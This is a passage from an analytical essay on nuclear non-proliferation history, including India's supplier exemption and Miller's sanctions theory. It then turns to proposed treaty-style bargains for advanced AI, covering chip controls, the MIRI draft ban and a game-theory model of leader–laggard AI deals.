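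Rice called the exemption a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation. Its supporters could point out that it put inspectors in more Indian plants and that India, an important new exporter, would follow the suppliers' rules without belonging to the group. India had stayed outside the treaty for forty years and was plainly not going to disarm to get reactors, so in their view the choice was between partial obligations and none.

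Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" on the day it was made (Kimball 2008). The strongest objection is that once India could import fuel for its inspected reactors, it could use more of its own uranium in the uninspected ones and in its weapons programme. The Arms Control Association also thought the Additional Protocol would be largely symbolic, since inspectors look for secret military work and India's military work was openly exempt.

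India also gave up little it wanted to keep. It had stopped testing ten years earlier, and it had no record of selling enrichment technology. Its main new commitments were a binding inspection agreement and adoption of the export guidelines. These have some value, particularly given what A. Q. Khan's network sold from Pakistan, but they do not limit India's arsenal.

Treaty members had reason to feel cheated. A non-nuclear-weapon state must give up the bomb and open all its plants to inspection to get what India received for opening only some of them. Pacific Forum's *NSG Waiver for India* reported fears that other countries would seek similar treatment. No member has left the treaty to do so, and a member that did probably would not get the same welcome, because India's size and its rivalry with China were much of its appeal to Washington.

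India gained uranium and new agreements with foreign suppliers, but American reactors were slow to arrive. A 2010 Indian law made equipment suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents. Kerr reported in 2012 that American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India.

### Chinese reactors and the bids for membership

Pakistan asked for an agreement like India's, and the United States refused, but Pakistan could still buy reactors from China. China had agreed in 1991 to build a small reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and when it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 it said it had already promised a second. It later built two more at Chashma and two much larger ones at Karachi, and claimed that an earlier agreement covered them as well. The United States disputed this but could not stop the sales.

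The sales are compatible with Article III of the treaty because IAEA inspectors have access to the Chinese-built reactors, but they meet the suppliers' 1992 condition only if one accepts China's claim. Russia had earlier used a similar argument to sell reactors to India. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes both countries' exports as tests of the group's credibility. Pakistan never received an exemption as India did, but in recent years it has produced about a sixth of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with roughly 3 per cent in India.

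India wants to join the suppliers' group itself. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's aims. The United States announced its support in 2010, and India applied in May 2016, but ten years later it was still not a member. China insisted that new members should belong to the treaty, and several other governments had doubts about admitting India alone. Pakistan had applied within days of India, and because the group decides by consensus, India could block Pakistan permanently if it joined first.

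### Israel

Israel lost less by staying outside the treaty than either of the others did. Bell (2023) counts deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view among the successes of American non-proliferation policy. The American laws of the 1970s that cut off aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing plants applied only to later transfers, so they did not cover the help France had given Israel long before.

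American officials were negotiating to sell power reactors to Israel, Egypt and Iran before India's 1974 test, but Israel never got one. Under the 1992 rule, it would have to open Dimona to inspectors first, so it still has no nuclear power station. This was a modest loss for a small country that could burn imported coal and, later, its own gas.

### Miller's case for the threat of sanctions

India's and Pakistan's experience suggests that sanctions do not work, and the record of imposed sanctions looks almost as poor. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that they stopped an existing weapons programme in only three of 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

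Miller thinks this count misses most of the effect. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) he argues that governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme, and that those with the most to lose never start. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on governments that have already decided to accept them. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters fifteen, and actual sanctions stop one of the other five. The record would show one success in five, although the policy changed sixteen of the twenty decisions.

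In Nicholas Miller's theory, the threat of US penalties works when the target believes it and depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection. He argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, he finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek a bomb after that, even after accounting for treaty membership. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, reports that nearly a dozen nuclear weapons programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple since.

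South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence for Miller's account. Both started weapons work before the American laws and probably did not expect punishment. They stopped when the United States threatened them. The theory could also explain Washington's mildness towards Israel, since an untested bomb is less likely to prompt neighbours to build their own. The historian Jayita Sarkar asks whether it also mattered that China and India, whose tests alarmed American officials most, were poor countries outside the West. Miller replies that he found few signs of this in the documents.

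Some other objections in the roundtable are harder to answer. Julia Macdonald points out that the suppliers' group appeared at about the same time as the sanctions laws, so their effects are hard to separate. Miller also infers governments' fears mostly from their actions, and he concedes that he has little evidence from inside those governments. Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that the growing strength of the treaty explains some of the change after 1976. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the American threat was weak. That supports his view that the treaty's existence was not enough to deter them. But none of the four had joined the treaty when its programme began, so these cases show little about whether membership restrains a state.

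His statistics have the same problem as Fuhrmann and Lupu's work on the treaty, because countries that chose close ties with Washington often felt protected and had less need for a bomb. Still, the Taiwanese and South Korean cases make it likely that the threat deterred some governments.

### Was the price high enough?

The cost of staying outside the treaty did not persuade India, Pakistan or Israel to join, largely because the penalties came late. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not exist when they refused to sign, and its requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities came eighteen years after India's first nuclear explosion. By then India had its own reactor design, and Pakistan and Israel had working enrichment or reprocessing plants. The penalties could slow civilian industry and make weapons work more expensive, but they could no longer affect the original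 decision.

Even a penalty announced in 1968 would probably have failed. Cheaper electricity or World Bank loans could not outweigh India's fear of China or Pakistan's fear of India, and both governments had reason to expect any punishment to end. The political scientist Andrew Coe, reviewing Miller's book, argues that inducements failed with Pakistan because it expected to receive them whether or not it stopped pursuing nuclear weapons.

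The pressure did affect how the three states behaved. Israel has never tested openly, and Pakistan waited to test until India had tested in 1998. India could now lose its foreign fuel if it tests again, which may be the most useful result of the 2008 exemption.

Sanctions had more effect when they threatened something a government needed for its survival, as American protection was for South Korea and Taiwan. A country that has joined the treaty and built a large civilian nuclear industry is also easier to punish, which is one of two reasons *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives for why reactors seldom lead to bombs. If South Korea, where the Carnegie Endowment found active discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons, did so, it would risk losing the imported fuel that supplies about a third of its electricity. India had no comparable industry to lose in 1968.

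## What would a similar bargain for advanced AI offer, and what would it ask?

The penalties for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late to change any government's first decision about joining. Researchers who propose similar agreements for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors, hope to set the terms earlier. Most of their plans would offer access to AI and the chips it requires, where the treaty offers civilian nuclear technology, and would limit the building of the most powerful systems, where the treaty bans bombs. The plans differ most on what the leading countries would have to give up.

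Four papers cover most of the range of proposals. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would have the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with states that regulate it and help keep dangerous systems from everyone else. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell the best chips only to states that accept inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop even the countries leading in AI from building it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu,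 Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares a non-proliferation regime, which it calls NPT+, with three alternatives, but does not draft an agreement.

Many researchers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual criticisms are that AI has uses across the economy, that it is hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

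### Chips in the place of uranium

To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Answering a single question afterwards takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, or compute. Specialists measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 10,000 times as many as it used for GPT-2.

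Belfield compares training advanced AI with enriching uranium, since both depend on an input that few can make and both need large plants that outsiders can find. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. In 2024, according to O'Keefe, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands made the machines needed to print them.

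The comparison is much weaker once training ends. A thief who takes enough uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb, but a model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who gets a copy has the whole model, and the owner still has it too. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that algorithms and data, the other main ingredients of AI, are also easy to copy, share and steal. Chips are therefore the ingredient governments can most easily control.

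Belfield would control training rather than the finished model. He thought that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 needed. The data centre would draw about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and would be hard to hide. This answers the objection about copying only for the largest models, and only while progress depends on ever larger training runs, which Belfield says he is assuming. It would not control weights that a company has already published or a spy has stolen. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, had set out for protecting weights.

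### What the recipients would get

Article IV of the nuclear treaty promised equipment, materials and information without saying how much. O'Keefe thinks an AI agreement would have to be more generous and more specific, because many people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises. He wants the states that expect help to lead in defining it. His list of possibilities includes subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash.

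These kinds of benefit sharing differ mainly in whether the supplier can take them back.

| Benefit | What the recipient gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Answers from a model on the supplier's computers | Yes, at once |
| A copy of a model | Its own set of weights | No |
| Compute | Reserved time in a foreign data centre, or chips of its own | Reserved time, yes; delivered chips, only with special hardware |
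| Technical knowledge | Training, advice and help with local versions | No |
| Share of income | Cash, or payments into a fund | Future payments only |

Selling access to a model is like selling electricity instead of a reactor. The supplier keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet through an API. Belfield also considers sending the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and serve local users faster. He compares this with an enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations under inspection, and says that somebody would have to monitor the licence holders. But IAEA inspectors look for missing material, and that method would not detect a copied file because the original stays in place.

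Owning chips would give a country more independence but carry more risk for the supplier. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a government break the agreement and "walk away with shared assets". Chips might be easier to disable than the reactors that worried exporters after North Korea's withdrawal. Belfield describes a chip design that would slow down or stop working unless the supplier kept sending signed approval. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such chips would withstand a well-funded attacker. They would also leave the buyer dependent on the seller's goodwill, as India was for its Tarapur fuel, so some governments would probably prefer to have fewer chips if the supplier couldn't disable them.

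The nuclear treaty has no counterpart to a share of the income from AI. O'Keefe argues for sharing it because the first countries to build powerful AI may take most of the gains, and because people who own few assets would struggle if AI replaced their labour. Money is also the safest benefit to give, since giving it does not in itself reveal anything about how to build a model. The sums under discussion have been small. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. By comparison, Belfield expected the largest data centre of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars.

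It may also be impossible to share the useful part of AI without the dangerous part. A supplier can sell a reactor without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but AI has no such clear division. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small drug company in North Carolina, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose researchers used AI methods, almost as an afterthought, to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted would be far more toxic.

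O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and he would restrict only models that prove dangerous in tests. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars, from their limits on AI development. But a drug company's search tool might well qualify for that exemption, in which case the limits would not address the kind of danger that the 40,000 molecules represent.

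### What Washington and Beijing already offer

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold China back. Belfield calls these controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for chips. The United States denied the technology to some countries without promising the others anything in return for restraint.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised the Trump administration to keep some kind of tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably, and use chips as leverage in deals with countries that both great powers were courting. This would give India and Israel, which never joined the nuclear treaty, favoured access to AI chips.

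In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) recommended that the US government keep developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in compute. It also advised making American AI applications widely available, so that fewer governments would want their own powerful data centres. That month Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

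China has tended to attach fewer conditions. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that an American-led bargain might have to compete with China's "more laissez-faire offers" of technological aid. Chinese companies also publish the weights of strong models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download without promising anything in return. OpenAI has done the same with its gpt-oss models. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

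None of these offers was a bargain like the nuclear treaty's. The American conditions mostly aimed to prevent smuggling and protect the American lead, and buyers did not have to renounce any kind of AI. This is closer to Atoms for Peace, under which Washington supplied friendly countries case by case. Such offers are also easy to change, and the diffusion rule lasted only four months. A government that gave up something permanently would want a firmer promise.

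### What the recipients would give up

The proposals limit chips, training runs or dangerous capabilities, and sometimes more than one of them.

Belfield would begin with a registry of who owns every state-of-the-art AI chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Next, companies would become responsible for chips that went missing in their care, and auditors would check a random sample. Later chips would have built-in security features, such as a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a coded signal. Finally, members would refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any state that had not satisfied an international AI agency. Like the IAEA, this agency would set standards, carry out inspections and share benefits.

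This rule is closer to the suppliers' 1992 requirement of full-scope safeguards than to Article III, but it would come before most countries could make the restricted goods themselves. Belfield also thinks a refusal would take effect quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years and a company must keep buying new ones to compete.

Scher and colleagues are more worried about old chips. They cite an estimate that improved methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A store of old chips could therefore become more dangerous over time, even as its owner fell behind. They want governments to find existing chips through company records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers. Belfield's approach is enough to stop an outsider reaching the frontier, but not to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

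The MIRI draft limits training runs directly:

- It bans any run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may use no more than 10²³.
- Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

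The ceiling is a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed, and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations that Belfield gives as the usual trigger for extra government scrutiny. Sixteen H100s working perfectly perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would pass the level that needs approval in about a week but take two years to reach the ceiling. The limit on unmonitored chips would make a banned run very slow, but it would not by itself stop somebody from training a smaller model without approval.

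Any fixed limit on training compute would weaken as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does now. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI models more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would go considerably further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not restrict what physicists may study.

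O'Keefe would have developers test their most capable models for specific dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing them. Common rules would determine whether and how a company could release a model with any of these abilities, and he expects that technical safeguards and ordinary policing would often be enough. Models with none would fall outside the agreement. This plan would restrict useful AI less than any of the others, so it best addresses the problem that the same system may be both useful and dangerous.

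Belfield notes that governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then, somebody can steal the weights. He therefore uses the amount of compute as a rough early warning. Testing also requires governments to agree on how much danger is too much.

### Private companies

Companies have built most of the leading AI models, and companies do not sign treaties. Nuclear inspectors have faced a milder version of this problem, since Article III covers private companies' nuclear material as well as the state's. A government can forbid a company to train a model just as it can forbid one to enrich uranium, and the MIRI draft relies on that power. Belfield adds that only five to ten companies matter at the frontier, and that a government could let them accumulate large numbers of chips on the condition that they comply.

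O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace would probably work best if companies did most of the development and governments regulated them in good faith. He expects more trouble if governments build the most powerful systems themselves, since a state may not want to regulate its own military project. He also thinks governments may be lenient with a national champion.

The involvement of large companies would still make inspections harder to negotiate. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres and have inspectors check for tampering with the monitoring equipment, without examining what the chips were computing.

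### What the leaders would owe

Instead of Article VI's promise of disarmament talks, O'Keefe would have the leading AI states hold their own developers to the common safety standard and pay for benefit sharing. Experts from a central organisation and from other members would check compliance, and a state that failed to comply could lose its membership and its access to chips. These duties are easier to verify than Article VI and would apply at once. But the leaders could keep building more powerful systems as long as they met the standard, and they would not have to let others catch up.

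Belfield's leaders would also regulate themselves under inspection, with no limit on how far they could go. He acknowledges that critics may find the agreement arrogant and unfair in the same way as the nuclear treaty. He also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the main companies would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. The American government would make the decisions after consulting the others, and China could not join because of the risk of espionage. He expects this to reduce the pressure to race and to cut corners on safety, but it would widen the gap between insiders and outsiders.

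NPT+ would combine a ban on spreading the technology with agreed norms on its use. States that already had powerful AI would keep it and, instead of promising to disarm, accept some limits on how they used it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that, of the multilateral options for a powerful military technology, only this one has a strong historical precedent. They think it may be a necessary foundation but doubt it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons.

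They compare NPT+ with three alternatives:

- **Intrusive monitoring.** States or an international body would supervise AI development everywhere, including in the leading countries. The great powers have never accepted inspection as intrusive as the IAEA's inspections of other countries. Secrecy matters more here too, because counting a state's explosives does not reduce them, but listing its cyber weapons can make them useless.
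- **An international monopoly.** One organisation would control the most advanced AI. Monitoring could be less intrusive, but governments might lose some of their sovereignty. In the 1940s the United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study that Hatz reviews.
- **Hegemony.** One country or company would get so far ahead that it controlled the technology without any agreement. They find this the most troubling option ethically, and perhaps not an unlikely one.

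They conclude that it is too early to tell which of the three negotiated options is most feasible. But they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which counts against the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a weapon early, but armies had many other weapons they could use.

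The case for restraining the leaders in AI depends on where the danger comes from. The nuclear treaty assumes that the world is safer with fewer nuclear powers. That logic fits AI well if the main danger is misuse, since fewer terrorists or hostile governments would have access. It fits badly if the main danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, because the companies or states already in the lead are the most likely to build such a system first. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear treaty did not stop four other states from getting the bomb. They think even one artificial superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

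The draft therefore puts the United States and China under the same ceiling as everyone else from the start, and subjects them to the same inspections. The ban would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Before it was lifted, researchers might need several years of success in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The two leading countries would immediately give up their freedom to advance, whereas the nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

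Some inequality would remain. At first the United States and China would be the only members of the agreement's governing council, and each could veto decisions by its technical body. The draft also limits new training more than the use of existing models. A company that had already trained a model with a hundred times the permitted compute could keep using it, while nobody else could legally train one like it. The date the agreement took effect would therefore work rather like the nuclear treaty's cut-off of 1 January 1967. Before signing, other countries might insist on a right to use those older models.

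The value of this depends on the chance that ASI would be disastrous. Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, though they do not fully defend that claim in the paper. They cite a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Governments that believe such estimates have a strong reason to stop the leaders. Those that worry mainly about terrorists could get much of what they want from O'Keefe's or Belfield's plan while giving up far less.

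Scher and colleagues concede that governments lacked the political will for their agreement in 2025, and they suggest approaching it in stages. Waiting is risky, though, because they want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous simply to run, and AI has become much more capable since they wrote.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main benefit | Main restraint | Leaders' own duty | Objection it answers best |
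|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | A choice of model use, compute, training or cash | Safety rules for models with dangerous abilities | Follow the same rules and fund the benefits | Useful and dangerous AI may be the same system |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The right to import the best chips | Inspected regulation of large training runs | Accept the same regulation | Private firms hold the technology |
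| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Protection from ASI and continued use of existing AI | A ban on large training runs and some research | Stop at the same ceiling | The danger may come from the leaders |
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Fewer states with dangerous AI | No spread of the technology | Keep to norms of use | None fully |

No proposal deals fully with copying. O'Keefe and Belfield would protect the weights of the strongest models, and the MIRI draft would stop developers from making stronger ones. Neither measure can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The best hope is that older models will matter less as defences improve, which is more likely if the models published so far turn out not to be very dangerous.

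The plans also disagree about China. O'Keefe and Belfield both rely on the control that America's allies have over the supply of chips. O'Keefe admits that his scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years if not decades from building such an industry, and expected it to stay outside his agency at first. He points out that his agreement, unlike current controls, would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

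The MIRI draft makes China a founder with a veto, so it depends less on keeping China short of chips than on the US and Chinese governments agreeing about the danger. That is closer to how Washington and Moscow made the nuclear treaty. The study of the Baruch Plan that Hatz reviews argues that Washington and Moscow could agree only because each could already destroy the other and both wanted to limit further proliferation. It argues that the major powers are unlikely to reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

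## When would both sides keep such an AI bargain?

No court could make the United States or China keep its word on AI, so an agreement between them would last only as long as each expected to do worse by breaking it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, to work out when that would be true. They borrow the nuclear treaty's basic trade, in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up pursuing another. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

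### Two states and a growing stock of knowledge

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the gap is the difference between the two stocks. Basic AI is useful straight away, for tasks from defence to marking homework. A state that accumulates enough knowledge reaches "transformative AI" (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic position of both states. Nobody knows how much knowledge is enough until one of them gets there. From then on, the winner receives a positive payoff in every period and the loser a negative one.

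Each period has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit of knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse. A failure harms both states, whichever of them caused it.
3. Both states see what has happened, and the one that is ahead decides how much knowledge to share.

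Knowledge that the leader shares never causes a failure, because the leader has already tried it out. The paper's main example uses these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit of one unit of basic knowledge, per period | 0.9 |
| Chance that a period's research produces a discovery | 40% |
| Chance that the next discovery is TAI | 10% |
| Average harm to each state from one state's research failures, per period | 0.25 |
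| Winner's reward per period after TAI | 1 |
| Loser's cost per period after TAI | 4 |
| Weight of next period's payoff compared with this period's | 95% |

The two states split the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows. Suppose the leader has 5 units of knowledge and the laggard has 3. Each state gets 0.45 per unit from the 3 they both have, and the leader gets 0.9 per unit from its other 2. Before costs, the leader's payoff for the period is 3.15 and the laggard's is 1.35.

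If both do research, the research lowers each side's payoff by 1 and failures lower it by another 0.5 on average, which leaves the leader with 1.65 and the laggard with −0.15. If only the leader does research, the leader gets 1.90 and the laggard gets 1.10. The laggard may still want to do research, because any discovery brings benefits in every later period.

### The deal, and the gap at which it works

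Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the two states start at 5 and 3, a discovery takes them to 6 and 4, and each gains 0.45 a period. The leader is certain to reach TAI first and does not share that final discovery. If the leader ever withholds a unit, or the laggard ever does research, both return to racing permanently.

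In the paper's example, whether they accept depends on the gap.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

A laggard one unit behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, and winning is worth 5 more per period than losing. Two units behind, its chances are poorer, so it does better by taking free knowledge and saving the cost of research.

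It is less obvious why the leader refuses at a wide gap. In the example, withholding one unit gives the leader an extra 0.45 in every later period, a discounted total of about 8.6. The laggard would then start researching, and its failures would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 a period, a discounted total of less than 5 even if the race never ended. The laggard would also catch up on old knowledge about as fast on its own as through the leader's transfers. The leader therefore gains by breaking the deal unless it might lose the race to TAI, which is less likely the wider the gap.

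A distant laggard would keep racing in this example too, even with no hope of reaching TAI first. Each discovery it makes for itself is also worth about 8.6, so a 40 per cent chance of one easily justifies the 1.25 it spends on research and the harm from its own failures.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on the values they chose. If basic AI is worth much less, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being offered anything. If failures are very harmful, a leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, just to prevent the laggard's accidents. If basic AI is worth too much compared with the risks, the two sides reach no deal, whatever the gap between them.

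Higher stakes can also make a deal easier. With the loss from coming second cut from 4 to 1 and everything else unchanged, the laggard accepted the deal at every gap. The leader refused it at every gap, because a leader with little to lose from coming second has little reason to share.

*Technology Competition and International Co-operation* (2013), which models commercial rivalry, finds that states expecting to lose refuse to cooperate when governments care about national success in technology and have very unequal chances of capturing new markets. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a distant laggard accepts because the deal leaves it better off. Whether a real laggard would accept depends partly on how much its government minds being second, which the model reduces to a single number in its payoffs.

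### Why sharing can hold where payment collapses

A leader might prefer to keep its discoveries to itself and pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager tested this too, and for some values payment works where sharing does not. But the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes, so the leader has less to fear and will pay less, which can make the arrangement collapse from the start.

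Suppose a laggard 10 units behind would drop out of the race anyway. The leader can then stop paying at a gap of 10 without consequences. The laggard foresees this and resumes research at a gap of 9, while it still has some chance. The leader foresees that in turn and stops paying at 8. Because each expects the other to break off a little earlier, they never make the deal. One large payment at the start does no better, since the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

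Payments are most likely to collapse when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard can expect many periods of payment before the leader loses interest in paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard stays the same distance behind, so its threat to resume racing stays as strong as it was at the start.

This complicates some of the AI proposals. O'Keefe worries about governments that would walk away with shared assets, and Belfield describes chips that a supplier could disable. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its side of the bargain because the laggard could walk away with what it has learned. They mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Such access would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the laggard's own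 knowledge would not grow and the leader could end the access once it was far enough ahead.

### Cheating in secret

So far, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also tried versions in which one of them cannot.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving knowledge from the leader. It cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would expose the research. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader, expecting this, offers nothing. For others the deal survives even though the leader cannot check, for instance when TAI is many periods away, or when failures are so likely or damaging that the chance of winning is not worth the risk.

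In the second version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard cannot demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit at fixed intervals. The gap widens or narrows with the leader's luck, and a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal may end even if the leader has not cheated. The deal can still work if discoveries are not too likely or too valuable, and each is unlikely to lead to TAI.

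These results support the claim that a bargain does not need perfect inspection. However, each version leaves only one state in doubt about the other, whereas the United States and China would both have doubts. The paper also argues that a state cannot cheat on a large scale without hiring people and buying equipment, which others would probably notice. That is more convincing for big training runs than for research on better methods, which a small team can do.

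*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds, in a separate model, that learning about a rival's abilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of winning.

### Does the nuclear treaty fit the model?

Stafford and Trager compare civilian nuclear technology to basic AI, and the bomb to TAI. On their reading, the superpowers agreed to share civilian technology because several countries could soon have built a bomb. In 1958, American intelligence had judged that some of the governments that later objected to the superpowers' draft could build one within a decade. Most countries then signed because they were not too close to a bomb and wanted help with nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager accept that Washington may not have meant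 its help as a reward for signing, but they think the promise was still essential to getting the treaty through.

India, which was close to a bomb and refused to sign, looks like a good example of a laggard too close to catching up to accept the bargain. Israel also fits, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on why so few states have the bomb, lists Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among the other states with weapons programmes that did not join at first.

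India's reason for refusing does not fit the model, in which a close laggard refuses because it may get there first. Five countries already had the bomb by 1968, so India could not be first. It was worried about China, a third state that would keep its bomb whatever help India got with reactors. Sweden was also close but joined, while Pakistan was years away and stayed out, so a country's distance from the bomb is a poor predictor of whether it joined.

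According to the paper, the bomb's existence simplifies the case without changing its basic logic, as if the leader had reached TAI at once. But in the paper's model, the contest ends when one state reaches TAI, and the other has no more moves. The treaty is good evidence that states will sometimes accept help with one technology and give up another, but much weaker evidence that the gap has to be just right.

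The events of 1946 fit the model better. According to the Carnegie Endowment, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union was one to two decades from a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of nuclear energy, came to think that Washington could insist on its own terms. "After all, we've got it and they haven't," he said. A leader in the model behaves this way when it believes the gap is wide. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, far sooner than Groves had expected.

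### The mutual vulnerability argument

*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues reviewed by Hatz, offers another explanation for the failure of 1946 and the success of 1968. It traces the treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other's weapons. On this view, the outcome depended on whether the leading country could still gain safety by staying ahead.

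Stafford and Trager argue that nuclear arms races can stop because once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, a second way of doing so adds little. They think AI is different, because each advance brings new income and new abilities, and the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. If they are right, the United States and China might never both feel they had enough.

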